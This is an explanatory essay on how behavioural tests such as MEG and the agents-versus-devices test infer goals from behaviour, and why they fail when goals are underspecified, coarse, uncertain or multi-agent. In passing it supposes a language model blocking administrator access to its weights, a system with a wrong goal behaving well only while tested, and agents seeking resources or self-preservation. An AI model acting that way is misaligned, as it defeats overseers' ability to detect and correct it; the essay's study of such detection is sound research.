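# Why behavioural tests of goal-directedness fail when goals are underspecified, coarse, uncertain or shared among agents

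## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. People constantly judge it, usually without noticing, when they explain what someone did by what that person wanted. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have built theories on this habit, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently tried to turn it into a measurement. Their behavioural tests attribute a goal, or a degree of goal-directedness, to a system based on what it does, without inspecting its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such tests rest on assumptions that fail outside toy settings. Whether they are right depends on what a behavioural test assumes, which is easiest to see in a toy setting.

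### The mouse and the cheese

A mouse sits in the middle of a small grid, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) introduce their test with this example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and Rajcic and Søgaard reuse the example for most of their objections.

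Suppose the mouse gets the cheese. An observer learns very little from one success, because a mouse that moves at random also succeeds half the time, and so does a mouse that always turns left. To tell these animals apart, the observer needs to know each one's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here a policy consists of two numbers, the chance of going left when the cheese is on the left and the chance of going left when it is on the right. These numbers are 1 and 0 for a mouse that always follows the smell, 0.5 and 0.5 for the random mouse, 1 and 1 for the left-turner, and 0.8 and 0.2 for a mouse that follows the smell four times out of five.

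The goal must also be stated precisely. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and MacDermott and colleagues use +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A policy's expected utility is its average over many runs. The mouse that always follows the smell scores 1, the four-in-five mouse scores 0.6, and a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores −1. The random mouse and the left-turner both score 0. A behavioural test is meant to detect predictability that comes from the goal. The left-turner's behaviour is perfectly predictable, but the idea that it wants cheese doesn't help predict it.

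Researchers often represent such a problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of causes and effects. The mouse's diagram starts with three variables: the position of the cheese (S), the mouse's move (D) and whether it gets the cheese (T). An arrow runs from S to D because the smell informs the move, and arrows run from both S and D to T because the outcome depends on both. These variables and arrows form an ordinary causal graph, which could also describe a system without goals. The graph becomes an influence diagram when the researcher marks D as a decision and adds a utility variable that depends on T.

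Arrows into a decision show what information is available when the agent decides, as *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, but the program has access only to a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an arrow into the decision from the step count but not from physical activity. The model also specifies how every variable except the decision behaves, and a policy specifies how the agent decides. This makes the diagram useful for testing, because a researcher can hold the grid and the cheese fixed, work out how a cheese-seeking mouse would move, and compare the answer with how the real mouse moves.

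However, treating D as a decision is part of the hypothesis, not something we observe in the animal's movements. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that a causal graph can represent the philosopher Daniel Dennett's physical stance, while an influence diagram can represent his intentional stance.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, one would use the laws of nature to trace the machine's electrical states, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The *design stance* takes less work. One assumes that the program works as designed and predicts its moves by following its instructions step by step. Dennett thought that the best machines of 1971 were already too complex even for that. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent assumes that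 the machine has certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and certain information about the board, and then works out the most rational move given both.

Another of Dennett's examples is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can all predict that it will go towards the cheese. To do so, we assume that the mouse believes the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. We then work out what it would be appropriate for the mouse to do. We do not need to know anything about its brain or its training.

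Dennett's later *True Believers* (1981) makes a much stronger claim, that to have beliefs and desires simply *is* to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. On this definition, everything seems to qualify. Dennett's own example is a lectern in a lecture hall, which we could correctly predict will stay put by describing it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. He replies that this description adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to fit. By the same standard, a goal, including the mouse's, has to predict behaviour better than the observer could without it. This is why MacDermott and colleagues compare their goal-based predictions with a baseline of random action.

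A good fit can also be an accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the rock's goal were to reduce the flow of water, it could hardly do better. To exclude such cases, the paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. The rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe. The paper also uses a mouse, this time on ice, which moves in the direction it chose three times out of four and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right obtains it in 70% of runs and choosing left in 30%. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing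 left.

This improves on passive observation, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an AI system that has finished training and no longer learns generally does not count as an agent, because it cannot adapt to the change. The agent is the system together with the training process that produced it. That answer may not satisfy someone who wants to know about the finished system, which is the one people use.

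Dennett says that the intentional stance does not make goals subjective. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is a matter of fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body. If they saw only particles, they would miss something real. They would not see that countless different movements of finger and voice would all have placed the same order for 500 shares. Dennett also rejects the suggestion that our status as believers lies "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase that Rajcic and Søgaard later chose for their title.

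Dennett concedes that two rival interpretations of the same individual may predict about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. He thinks such ties are negligible in practice for humans, whose connections to the world are so rich that few interpretations fit. Many interpretations fit a thermostat, however, since the same mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. A mouse with two possible moves is much closer to the thermostat than to a human, at least in the data available to the experimenter.

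### Goals as inner causes

Many philosophers think that predictive success is the wrong test of whether something has a goal. On the "standard theory" of action, which descends from Donald Davidson, an action is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry reports that most defenders of this theory are realists, who hold that we may ascribe a goal only to something that has the right internal states, with the right content. For them, behaviour is evidence of a goal, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

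Two mice might both follow the smell of cheese every time, one because it has some inner representation of the cheese and how to reach it, and the other because a reflex turns it towards the stronger smell. A realist would say that only the first mouse wants the cheese. Dennett would ask whether the two ever behave differently. They probably would if, for example, a barrier forced them to move away from the smell before they could reach the cheese, and a behavioural test could then detect the difference. But if they behaved identically in every possible situation, Dennett would see no difference in what they want, while the realist would still say that only the first wants the cheese.

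Intuition does not clearly favour the realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we have no idea what goes on in his head.

Dennett separates the claim that behaviour shows a real pattern, which he regards as confirmed beyond doubt, from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it, which he finds plausible but unproven. A behavioural test needs only the first claim. Rajcic and Søgaard are inconsistent on this point. Early in their paper they say that accounts like Dennett's take a goal to *cause* the behaviour associated with it, but later they write that his approach presumes no such causal relationship. The later description is accurate. This matters for their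 objections, because an argument that there is no goal inside the agent would damage the realist's view but not Dennett's.

### Why test AI systems for goals?

Programmers gave the chess computer of 1971 its goals. Developers train modern AI systems instead, and a trained system may come to pursue a goal that nobody specified. Rajcic and Søgaard, though sceptical, accept that noticing such goals is an understandable aim of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Their AI counterpart to the mouse is a large language model that runs on a server and may or may not be trying to block administrator access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without a clear idea of the direction. The investigator then has to search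 through many candidate goals instead of testing one.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written out as text to reach a goal square. Some of the grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The pickup rate is compatible both with the model having a second, unrequested goal of collecting keys and with the key only distracting it.

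The other reason for wanting these tests is prediction. A policy estimated from observation covers only the situations already observed. If we move the mouse to a large maze, we can't use our two numbers to predict what it will do, but if we hypothesise that it wants cheese, we can still predict that it will head for the cheese by whatever route it can find. For AI systems, the untested situations are often the worrying ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that pursuing a goal can become harmful in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and that capable agents may seek resources or self-preservation as a means to many different goals.

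Arghal and colleagues add two warnings about inferring goals from behaviour. An agent may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability. A system with the wrong goal may also behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal. The second problem is more serious for safety, since watching the system behave well under similar conditions for longer would not expose the wrong goal.

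### The critique and its four conditions

Rajcic and Søgaard sort their objections to behavioural tests into three classes. *Syntactic* problems arise when a definition fails to distinguish pursuing a goal from having the power to affect it. If nothing the mouse does changes the outcome, for example, random wandering is as good a strategy as any. They think these problems are easy to repair. *Conceptual* problems arise because a goal can be described in more or less detail, and the terms used to describe it have unclear boundaries. They think definitions precise enough to remove this ambiguity would be impractical and might not carry over beyond toy examples. *Measurement* problems arise when other agents influence the one being tested, because the model must then include what each agent expects the others to do, and the computation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a goal-directedness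 score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure of the system itself.

Arghal and colleagues condense this critique into four conditions under which behavioural methods can fail: underspecified goals, coarse goals, uncertainty and multiple agents. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Condition in Arghal and colleagues | Class in Rajcic and Søgaard | A question about the mouse |
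|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Syntactic (nearest match) | If the grid contains no cheese, is a wandering mouse looking for it? |
| Coarse goals | Conceptual, under "granularity" | Does it want food, cheese or this piece of cheese? |
| Uncertainty | Conceptual, under "uncertainties" | Would cream cheese do? Would legal ownership of the cheese? |
| Multi-agent settings | Measurement | Is a mouse that walks away from the cheese bad at smelling, or bluffing a rival? |

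Underspecification is the loosest match, because Rajcic and Søgaard have no heading of that name. It includes the grid without cheese, where the hypothesis "the mouse wants cheese" does not determine which behaviour would count for or against it. It also includes some questions they raise before their classification begins, such as whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, or whether a mouse that wants cheese only together with olives wants cheese at all. Those questions are about meaning and cannot be answered by repairing a formula. Underspecification therefore covers both a defect that Rajcic and Søgaard consider easy to fix and an ambiguity of the sort they call insurmountable.

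The term "uncertainty" can also mislead. Rajcic and Søgaard mean the observer's uncertainty about what the goal includes. But a mouse may also be wrong about where the cheese is, and then it can act sensibly on its own beliefs while appearing not to care about cheese. Arghal and colleagues address this separate problem when they argue that an agent's actions should be judged against its own picture of the grid as well as against the real grid.

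## How do the tests turn behaviour into a score?

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their objections at *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a test that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced the mouse example. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. An earlier test compares goal-based explanations with mechanical ones, and the two tests can give conflicting results for the same system.

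### Scoring the mouse

To apply MEG, a researcher first chooses a decision variable and a target, which is the variable the agent might care about. In the mouse example, the decision variable is the mouse's move and the target is whether it gets the cheese. The researcher also needs a utility function for the target, which here assigns the +1 and −1 from before.

We can use this utility function to predict what a perfect cheese-seeker would do, but real agents make mistakes. If we predicted that the mouse would always follow the smell, a single wrong turn would prove the prediction false. The second step is therefore to make a separate prediction for every level of success the mouse could have, from an expected utility of −1 to 1.

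Many policies can have the same expected utility. A mouse that follows the smell 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on, has an expected utility of 0.6. So does a mouse that always follows it when the cheese is on the left but only 60% of the time when the cheese is on the right. The second mouse's preference for the left has nothing to do with cheese, so a prediction based only on wanting cheese shouldn't include it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random policy at each level of expected utility, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy is zero when the action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. At 0.6, the most random policy is that of the first mouse, which is equally reliable on both sides.

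For a single decision, these most-random policies all have the same form, which researchers call *soft-optimal*:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}$$

Here *s* is what the agent observes, *d* is an action, and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that action given the observation. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. For the mouse, the chance of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 50% when β is 0, 88% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2.

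The third step is to find the β that predicts the mouse best. MacDermott and colleagues grade a prediction by averaging the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each of the mouse's actions. A perfect prediction gets 0 and anything worse gets a negative number. For the four-in-five mouse the best β is log 2, because the formula then gives exactly 80%, and the average is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

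The last step is to subtract the grade of a random guess, which is log ½ = −0.69 when there are two possible moves. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction has an infinite β and is never wrong, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

When an agent makes several decisions, the score adds up the gain over guessing from each one:

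$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the agent's actual policy, Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |D| is the number of available actions. This version holds for *Markov decision processes*, problems in which the agent needs to know only the current state to choose well. The general definition takes the maximum over the most-random policies directly.

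The score uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the *nat*. A score of 0.19 nats means that, averaged over many runs, the mouse's actual moves are about 1.2 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under a coin flip. One run is weak evidence, but the ratios from separate runs multiply, so after 20 runs the cheese hypothesis will typically be ahead by a factor of almost 50.

The left-turner from the previous section scores 0, because no value of β predicts its moves better than guessing. The mouse that favours the left scores 0.19, exactly the same as the evenly unreliable one. The first mouse's behaviour is more predictable overall, but the score counts only the predictability that the cheese explains.

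### Properties of the score

The numbers in a utility function are largely arbitrary. We could give the mouse utilities of +2 and −2, or 100 and 0, without changing its preferences. A measure of goal-directedness should therefore not change when we stretch or shift the scale, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG doesn't. If we double the utilities, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same.

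Earlier methods lack this property. MEG adapts one from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In the original version, a researcher could put a utility function directly into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1. The average log-probability for a mouse that always finds the cheese would then be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so the same mouse would seem keener on cheese just because we had chosen larger utilities.

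The proof also covers multiplication by a negative number, which turns a liking for cheese into a dislike of it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. The best prediction for it has a β of minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance was an accident, and a mouse that never reaches the cheese is not avoiding it by chance. They note that one could instead make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than a random policy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines *capability-conditioned goal-directedness* (GD) as the share of its achievable performance that an agent delivers. GD is negative when the agent does worse than a random policy.

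The unsigned version has some merit for someone worried about an AI system, because a system that reliably works against a goal is at least as interesting as one that reliably works towards it. But we could not tell the two apart from the number alone, and would have to look at β or at the outcomes.

MEG is never negative. It is zero when the policy is random or when the agent's decisions have no causal influence on the target. Its upper limit is the sum, over all decisions, of the natural logarithm of the number of available actions, so it is 0.69 for one choice between two moves and 6.9 for ten such choices. Comparing scores between tasks is therefore risky, because an agent in a long task has more opportunities to show that it has a goal and can score higher than a more single-minded agent in a short one.

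An agent reaches the maximum score if its policy is the only optimal one, or the only worst one. Suppose the mouse had three exits and two of them led to the cheese. A mouse that always got the cheese would score log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, out of a possible log 3 = 1.10. The cheese hypothesis rules out one exit but doesn't predict which of the other two the mouse will use. The lower score makes sense if the score measures evidence, because a mouse choosing exits at random would also get the cheese two times out of three.

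### Larger problems and unknown goals

In a task with many steps, the value of a move depends on what the agent will do later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this with *soft value iteration*, which starts from the last decision and works backwards. The value of an action at the last step is its expected utility. At each earlier step *t*, it is the immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values available at the next step:

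$$Q_t(d, s) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, Q_{t+1}(d', s')}\right]$$

The softening assumes that the agent will be as fallible later as it is now. Replacing the expected utilities in the soft-optimal formula with these values gives the predicted policy for the whole task.

If the researcher knows which utility function to test, the algorithm only has to find β. It starts with some β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares that policy's expected utility with the agent's. It raises β if the agent does better and lowers β if the agent does worse. For the four-in-five mouse, starting from β = 0, the policy's expected utility is 0 and the mouse's is 0.6, so the algorithm raises β until it reaches log 2, where the policy also gets 0.6. The search can't get stuck at the wrong β because there is only one peak.

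Often the researcher suspects that the agent has a goal but doesn't know what it is. MEG for an unknown goal is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse and its cheese, there are only three possibilities to check, because stretching or shifting the utility scale doesn't change the score: the mouse wants cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. In bigger problems, the researchers use a neural network to assign a utility to each state, and adjust the network and β together to raise the score. This search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

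They tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The researchers made the agent progressively more random by raising ε, which sets how often it departs from the best action to act at random. The scores, in nats, fell almost to zero:

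| Randomness (ε) | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The score moves in the right direction, but the size of the drop is surprising. An optimal policy in the same environment scored 37.8 for the true reward, so a little randomness removed more than 90% of the score. A likely reason is that soft-optimal agents make mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little, while this agent was as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. The best β is the one at which the model gets as much reward as the agent. A few falls reduce the agent's reward enough to make that β low, and the model then predicts frequent mistakes everywhere. An agent can therefore head for the goal most of the time and still score low, if it makes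 the kind of mistakes to which the model assigns a low probability.

The unknown-goal scores fell less, probably because the neural network could find utility functions for which those errors mattered less. But the unknown-goal search reached an average of only 34.3 for the optimal policy, while the true reward gave 37.8. If the network could represent the true reward, a perfect search would have found at least 37.8, so the search seems to have stopped too early.

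### What a researcher needs to compute MEG

A researcher can use recordings of the agent in place of its policy by averaging over the recorded runs, but recordings alone are not enough to compute the score. Footage of a mouse turning left does not show what would have happened if it had turned right, and without knowing that, we can't work out what a cheese-seeker would have done. MacDermott and colleagues therefore need to be able to run different policies in the environment and measure the results. They can treat the environment as a black box, without a full causal model of it. This is trivial for a grid, but it would take a good simulation for an AI system that deals with customers or manages a company's servers.

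Rajcic and Søgaard object that explaining behaviour by an optimal strategy is often computationally impossible. MEG does not assume that the agent is optimal, but the objection is still relevant because the researcher has to solve the decision problem to compute the soft-optimal policies. MacDermott and colleagues concede that this may be intractable in large problems and describe their experiments as preliminary.

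A score also applies only to the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in the first move can lead to different parts of the environment, and may then have very different scores even though they would behave identically everywhere else. This seriously limits the score's use for predicting how a system will behave in new conditions. Arghal and colleagues write that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think that agents built from language models are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

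### Agents and devices

MEG's only alternative hypothesis is random action. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a stronger alternative, which is to describe the system as a *device*. We do this by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". To describe the system as an *agent*, we give a goal and assume that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Any system can be described either way, and the test measures which kind of description better accounts for what the system did.

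The calculation uses Bayes' rule, with each kind of description starting at 50%. Let M_g be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d the same average over all the candidate rules. The probability that the system is an agent is then

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

These averages can be weighted. In the general version of the test, a goal or rule that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. This preference for simplicity stops us from explaining everything with a goal. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For the Go-playing network in AlphaGo, the goal is the simpler explanation, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, while a mechanical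 description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

This comparison is hard to make fair. If a rule can be any computer program, it can include a planner that pursues goals, so describing an agent as a device never adds much more than the planner's length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But the agent side of the comparison isn't penalised for the time spent planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. They propose to correct for this by doubling the penalty on complicated goals. The verdict can therefore depend on how the observer sets up the comparison, which they accept, calling the result a subjective probability.

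Their experiments used a much simpler version. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only candidate goals were the balloons, equally weighted. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. Simplicity mattered only because the device description's probability had to be divided among so many rules. The table shows how badly each kind of description predicted the triangle's path, in nats, so lower numbers are better.

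| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changing its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

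The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one, because the clumsy trip was longer and the blue balloon was hard to reach. The verdict on the triangle that changed its target depended on the assumption that agents occasionally switch goals. Without that assumption, the agent description had a figure of 92.1 and lost to the device description, so an observer who doesn't allow for goal changes can mistake an agent for a device.

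### Where the verdicts differ

The same formulas work for the mouse. Suppose an observer watches ten runs, five with the cheese on each side. The agent hypothesis is that the mouse wants cheese and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The device hypothesis is that the mouse has some fixed chance of going left for each of the two smells, and that the two chances are independent. The results for five mice are as follows, assuming that the four-in-five mouse succeeds in eight runs and the random mouse in five.

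| Mouse | MEG | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the smell | 0.69 | 77% |
| Follows it four times out of five | 0.19 | 65% |
| Moves at random | 0 | 56% |
| Always goes left | 0 | 1% |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 77% |

The left-turner and the random mouse have the same MEG score, but only the left-turner is clearly a device. Neither hypothesis explains the random mouse, and the test has no third option, so the probability that the mouse is a device stays close to the initial 50%. Both hypotheses also predicted the random triangle's path slightly worse than giving four moves equal probability would have (138.6 nats), but the test still gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. Researchers using this test should check how well the winning hypothesis fits, as well as its probability.

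The two numbers also respond differently to more data. If the first mouse keeps following the smell for 100 runs, the probability that it is an agent rises to 96%, while its MEG score stays at 0.69. The extra runs give the observer more reason to be confident that the mouse is an agent, but they don't change how strongly the goal shapes its behaviour in each run, which is what MEG measures.

The tests would differ more sharply on a thermostat. If it always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, the goal of keeping the temperature steady predicts its behaviour perfectly, so it should get the maximum MEG score. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between agent and device, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Their answer seems closer to Dennett's reason for dismissing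 the lectern, which was that the goal adds nothing to what we could predict without it. MEG has a much lower standard, since the goal only has to predict better than a random guess.

Both tests also need some protection against goals invented to fit the behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and a believed environment. In that combination, the system believes that doing anything other than what it does would end all hope of success. The left-turner, for example, might believe that a single right turn would end its chances. They conclude that being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems, and present this as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question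 whether the distinction can be drawn in this way even in principle.

The challenge is weaker against a test that penalises complexity, because a goal that spells out every move is as long as the behaviour it is meant to explain. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions would often be useful, and say their framework lacks a way to rank better and worse ones. MacDermott and colleagues protect MEG from the challenge by letting the researcher leave the agent's own actions out of the target. If we asked whether the left-turner wants to be on the left, it would get the maximum score of 0.69. Asking about the cheese avoids this, but the result then depends on whether the researcher picked a sensible target.

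Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid picking a target. They note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, and propose a ratio that is easier to estimate. The numerator is the probability of getting the agent's policy by drawing a reward function at random and then finding a policy close to optimal for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. To estimate the ratio, they generate many policies each way and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p / (1 − p).

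In small random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature for the classifiers was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which policies built from rewards did less often. In a harder check, Xu and Rivera took trained policies for a simulated taxi game and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against their classifiers, but they also question whether the check used the right definition of coherence.

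## What happens when the goal is too loosely specified to test?

We can test a claim about what the mouse wants only if some behaviour would count against it. A goal is *underspecified* when the hypothesis does not determine which behaviour that would be. Suppose the hypothesis is that the mouse is equally happy with every outcome. The matching utility function gives every outcome the same number, so every policy has the same expected utility and is therefore optimal. The cheese-seeker, the left-turner and the random mouse all fit this hypothesis, so observing the mouse's behaviour could not refute it.

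A goal can also fit because someone has tailored it to the behaviour, as when we say that the left-turner turns left because it wants to be on the left. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. Everything has some goal in this sense, so a test has to restrict the goals it considers.

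### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

Restricting the goals is not enough, because behaviour also depends on how an agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent this with a *planner*, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

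Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. For a mouse that always follows the smell of cheese, their construction gives at least four explanations.

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It picks the best move |
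| To avoid cheese | It picks the worst move |
| Nothing | It follows the smell whatever it wants |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It picks the move with the highest immediate reward |

These explanations predict the same action in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of a milder ambiguity, which they could reduce by watching an agent they knew to be optimal act in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even when the observer knows the whole policy and environment.

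Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, as Orseau and colleagues do when they compare agents with devices. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the mouse contains its policy, since we can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more instructions turn that policy into the explanation "it wants nothing and does this anyway", so this empty explanation is never much longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little length, because it only takes two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the mouse loves cheese and pursues it competently or hates cheese and gets every decision backwards.

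They also argue that for humans the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty one, because it must describe every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The formal results also depend on a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, though most ordinary languages seem to qualify.

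Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. MEG's soft-optimal formula builds in one, that the mouse's chance of making a move depends on how good the move is. This excludes the mouse that wants nothing and follows the smell anyway, but not the backwards cheese-hater, because β can be negative. To exclude that mouse too, we have to assume that β is positive, which is sensible, but we did not learn this from the mouse's behaviour.

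How much the ambiguity matters depends on why we want to know the goal. An observer who only wants to predict the mouse's next move can use any of the four explanations. The choice matters once someone intervenes in the planning, because a backwards cheese-hater would start to avoid cheese if we could repair its judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with AI systems that infer what people want in order to help them, where a wrong choice can have serious consequences. If such a system makes no assumptions about human rationality, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will make its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

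### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Even with a definite goal and a sensible planner, the environment can make a hypothesis untestable. Rajcic and Søgaard give three variations on the mouse in the grid in which, they argue, random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. In the first, the grid contains no cheese. In the second, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

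With no cheese in the grid, the mouse misses it on every run, so every policy has an expected utility of −1. Since only one level of expected utility is achievable, there is only one prediction to test, which comes from the most random policy and has the mouse going left half the time. A random guess gives the same prediction, so the MEG score for the cheese hypothesis is log ½ − log ½ = 0, whatever the mouse does.

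The stone has one available action, staying where it is. The cheese hypothesis and random choice both give this action a probability of 1, so the score is log 1 − log 1 = 0. If we instead modelled the stone as choosing between two "moves" that both leave it in place, it would miss the cheese on every run, and the calculation would be the same as for the empty grid.

For the black hole, suppose that falling in is worth +1. Both moves then have an expected utility of 1, and the soft-optimal formula gives the probability of going left as

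$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\beta}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

for every value of β. The prediction is again a coin flip, and the score is again 0.

MacDermott and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that MEG is zero whenever there is no causal path from the agent's decisions to its utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this covers the stone. It also covers the empty grid if we draw the diagram without an arrow from the mouse's move to the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that it covers the black hole, because the mouse's move does change the route it takes to its end. They think the answer depends on how one formalises the example.

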